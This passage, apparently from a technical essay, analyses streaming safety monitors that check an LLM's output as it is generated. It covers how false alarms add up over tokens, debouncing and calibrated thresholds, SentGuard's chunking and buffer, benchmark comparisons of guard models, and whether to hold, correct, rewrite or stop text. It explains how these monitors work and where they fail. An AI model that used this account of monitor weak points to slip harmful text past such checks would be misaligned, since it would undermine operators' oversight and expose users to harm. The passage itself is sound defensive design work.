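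Even a filter that checks text before releasing it may act too soon. *Withholding the Completing Chunk* gives an example rule that blocks any text containing both "color" and "shape" as whole words. If the text already contains "color" and the next piece is "shape", the filter withholds that piece and ends the stream. But the next letter could have been "s", and "shapes" doesn't match the rule. Waiting for one more character would have avoided the false alarm.

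### How false alarms add up

If errors are independent, a monitor that checks every token with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent per check has a 39 per cent chance of wrongly stopping a 500-token answer, as calculated earlier. The chance rises to 86 per cent for 2,000 tokens, but is 1.6 per cent if the monitor makes 16 checks, one per clause or short sentence.

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes a way to reduce false alarms, called debouncing, in which the monitor acts only when it flags two tokens in a row. If each safe token has a 0.1 per cent chance of being flagged and the errors are independent, debouncing lowers the chance of wrongly stopping a safe 500-token answer from 39 per cent to about 0.05 per cent.

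The Streaming Content Monitor stops an answer after k alarms, which need not be consecutive. With independent errors and k = 4, it would wrongly stop about 0.17 per cent of 500-token answers. Because the count never resets, this rises to about 14 per cent for 2,000-token answers. A fixed k therefore suits answers of similar length.

In practice, false alarms cluster, which weakens both rules. Suppose each token still has a 0.1 per cent chance of a false alarm overall, but a false alarm on one token raises the chance on the next to 50 per cent. False alarms then come in runs of two on average, and about 22 per cent of 500-token answers contain at least one. Requiring two in a row lowers this only to about 12 per cent, and requiring four in total lowers it to about 4 per cent. If a monitor misclassifies a whole topic, it may fire on nearly every token, and neither rule will help.

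On real responses, Li and colleagues found that raising k increased the share of alarms that were correct from about 84 to 98 per cent, but reduced the share of harmful responses caught from about 99 to 91 per cent. They suggest a low k for children's content and a higher one for customer service. The 98 per cent depends on FineHarm's mix of harmful and benign responses. Given that mix, it implies that the monitor wrongly flagged about 1.5 per cent of benign responses. If one response in a thousand were harmful, about 6 per cent of alarms would be correct with the same error rates.

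A more reliable approach is to set the threshold using whole answers. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, count a harmless answer as a false alarm if the monitor fires at any step. They then choose the most sensitive threshold for which

(n/(n + 1)) × R + 1/(n + 1) ≤ ε,

where n is the number of harmless answers in a calibration set, R is the share of them that the monitor flags, and ε is the false-alarm rate the operator will accept. With 999 harmless answers and a limit of 1 per cent, the monitor may flag at most nine. This takes correlated errors into account automatically, because they are already in the calibration answers. The guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets, and it holds only if real traffic resembles them.

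*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) also sets its false-alarm limit per exchange, at 0.1 per cent of ordinary chats. If errors were independent across tokens, a monitor would need a false-alarm rate of about two in a million per token to meet that limit on a 500-token answer.

A good threshold cannot make up for scores that poorly distinguish harmful from harmless text. Schirmer and colleagues' method caught nearly all the harmful FineHarm responses when it used scores from the Streaming Content Monitor, but it caught less than 80 per cent of harmful responses when it used Llama Guard's scores on conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful answers.

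### SentGuard's hidden buffer

SentGuard makes fewer checks and gives each one more text. A simple program splits the output into chunks at punctuation marks, and each check covers the user's question and the whole answer so far. A buffer holds back each chunk until it passes the check, while the main model writes the next one.

Running checks while the main model writes adds little delay once the first chunk has appeared. Yu and colleagues simulated answers averaging 160 tokens in 16 chunks, with each check taking 36 milliseconds. Pausing the main model for every check would add 576 milliseconds. Running the checks as it writes adds only the 36 milliseconds needed for the final check, at generation speeds of up to 160 tokens a second.

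SentGuard labels each prefix safe, uncertain or unsafe. The main streaming tests counted "uncertain" as unsafe, which favours early detection over avoiding false alarms. Across five benchmarks, SentGuard caught an average of 90.5 per cent of unsafe responses within two sentences and flagged 7.41 per cent of safe ones at some point. The false-alarm rate ranged from 4.5 per cent on WildGuardTest to 15.2 per cent on Safe-RLHF.

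Whether those rates justify stopping answers depends on how common harmful answers are. If one answer in a thousand is harmful, a monitor with these average rates would wrongly stop about 82 answers for every harmful one it stopped within two sentences. The monitor would be worthwhile only if letting a harmful answer through were at least about 82 times as bad as wrongly stopping a harmless one. Ordinary traffic should cause fewer false alarms than these benchmarks, which contain many sensitive questions.

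Yu and colleagues also built StreamSafe, a dataset of about 62,000 full and partial conversations, to train and test the monitor. Its test responses include reasoning traces. The table compares SentGuard with other monitors on StreamSafe. The four classifiers listed below SentGuard were built to judge complete responses, but the streaming test required them to judge every prefix. SentGuard's false-alarm rate is inferred from its average over the five benchmarks.

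| Monitor | Safe responses flagged at some point | Unsafe responses caught within two sentences | F1 on finished responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| SentGuard | about 4.8% | 89.8% | 98.7 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B | 45.4% | 52.0% | 95.3 |
| WildGuard 7B | 45.2% | 61.5% | 95.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 59.4% | 74.8% | 91.8 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 27.1% | 30.8% | 91.0 |
| GPT-5.5, prompted | 7.4% | 31.1% | 95.8 |

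WildGuard and Qwen3Guard-Gen are accurate on finished responses but flag nearly half of the safe ones when they judge every prefix. An error rate of less than 4 per cent per check would cause this over 16 independent checks. The harmful options that models consider in their reasoning traces probably add to these false alarms.

The gap is much smaller on other tests. On XSTest, Qwen3Guard-Gen flagged 5.2 per cent of safe responses and SentGuard flagged 4.6 per cent. On BeaverTails, Llama Guard 4 had fewer false alarms than SentGuard. SentGuard's large lead on StreamSafe probably overstates its general advantage, because SentGuard, unlike the other monitors, was trained on data built in the same way as that test.

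### Where to cut the text

SentGuard's program also cuts at commas, so its "sentences" are often only parts of sentences. It would check "Vaccines cause autism," before the attribution that follows had arrived. The comma suggests that more text is coming, but SentGuard could still label the chunk unsafe or, if the chunk passed, show it to the user without the attribution. The program also doesn't recognize decimals, so it would cut "Take 2.5 mg" after the decimal point.

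Cutting only at full stops would keep the vaccine sentence whole and add little delay, since its roughly 16 tokens take 0.2 seconds to write at 80 tokens a second. A longer buffer delays the start of the answer, but the text can then appear at its usual speed. Waiting for a correction two paragraphs later would take several seconds, which most users would notice.

Some systems use much larger chunks. NVIDIA's *Stream Smarter and Safer* recommends 200 to 256 tokens for checks that need more context, such as those for hallucinations, and 128 for a faster response. Each check also includes earlier text, 50 tokens by default. A 200-token chunk usually contains both a claim and its correction, but a fixed-length cut can fall mid-sentence, and would split a given 16-token sentence about one time in 13. Like AWS, NVIDIA offers a setting that shows text before checking it.

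A longer buffer helps only if the monitor can change its assessment after a correction. StreamSafe labels every prefix after an unsafe one as unsafe, unless the first label was a mistake. *Kelp* makes a similar assumption in training. A retraction would therefore count as unsafe, as it would under the Qwen team's onset labels. False medical claims don't clearly fit any of StreamSafe's eight categories of harm, so SentGuard's results give little evidence of how it would treat the vaccine sentence.

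No single unit suits every kind of text, so a monitor could release routine text at the next comma and hold a doubtful claim until the end of the sentence after it. Waiting is most useful when the next words are likely to change the decision, and a forecasting monitor could estimate when that is.

### Holding, flagging, correcting and stopping

F in the stopping rule is the loss caused by a particular response to a false alarm. A gentler response has a lower F, so a monitor can use it at a lower probability. With M = 2, a response with F = 1 needs a probability above 33 per cent, while one with F = 0.1 needs only about 5 per cent, provided it prevents the same harm.

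Holding the text is the mildest response, but the system still needs a rule for what to do next. A second model can check the text during the pause. Kramár and colleagues rely on a probe that needs little compute when its score is very low or very high, and send the cases in between to a language model. In their tests on users' prompts, sending 8 per cent of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error rate than either system alone, though the estimates were uncertain. *PGuard* can similarly send only flagged text to a slower model that reasons about it. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) tested a monitor for text and images and found that referring the least certain half of cases elsewhere cut the error rate on the rest from 17.2 to 5.5 per cent.

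A monitor can also flag a sentence as doubtful without removing it. This does little harm if the sentence is true, but if the sentence is harmful, the user still reads it in full. Adding a correction works better against a false claim, although some readers may keep the original claim in mind, and a correction can't undo the disclosure of an address. Stopping the output prevents any harm in the text that would have followed, but it also prevents the model from correcting itself.

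Another option is to discard the latest text and have the model rewrite it. The Qwen team tested this with a 40-token buffer and up to five attempts. On one measure, the share of safe responses from Qwen3-4B without reasoning rose from 47.5 to 85.7 per cent, and their quality also improved. This added an average wait of about 70 tokens, or just under a second at 80 tokens a second. With reasoning, the share rose from 43.8 to 72.0 per cent and the wait was 101 tokens.

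*MAS-Guard* (2026), a system for monitoring groups of AI agents, can allow an action, give the agent feedback, ask the user for approval or block the action. When its monitors disagree, it applies the most restrictive verdict. This makes the result predictable, but false alarms add up across monitors as well as over time. Ten independent monitors that each wrongly block 1 per cent of actions would together wrongly block almost 10 per cent.

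### The vaccine claim and the home address

The table applies these options to the two examples, using the same F and M as before. It assumes that adding a correction repairs three-quarters of the damage from the false vaccine claim, leaving a loss of 0.5, and that an unnecessary correction causes a loss of 0.5 because it confuses the reader. If the monitor stops the text after the claim appears on the screen, the reader is left with the false claim, a loss of 2. In the last column, the monitor sees the next few words and then takes the option with the lowest loss. The table does not include the loss from the delay.

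| Text so far | Let it run | Stop | Add a correction | Wait, then choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Vaccines cause autism", hidden | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| "Vaccines cause autism", on screen | 0.80 | 2.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| "Vaccines cause autism.", on screen | 1.70 | 2.15 | 0.50 | depends on the next sentence |
| "Her home address is", hidden | 14.70 | 0.70 | no help | 0 |
| "Her home address is", on screen | 14.70 | 0.70 | no help | 14.70 |

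Once "Vaccines cause autism" is on the screen, stopping the model is the worst choice because it cuts off any attribution that might follow. The monitor should let the model continue and add a correction if the sentence ends there. Pausing would only leave the bare claim on the screen for longer.

In the address example, stopping immediately is the best choice if the text is already streaming, even though it will be a mistake seven times in ten. The estimates would have to be badly wrong to change this, because stopping has the lower expected loss unless the chance of an address is below 2 per cent. If the monitor first fires after the full address has appeared on the screen, stopping can only prevent further disclosures.
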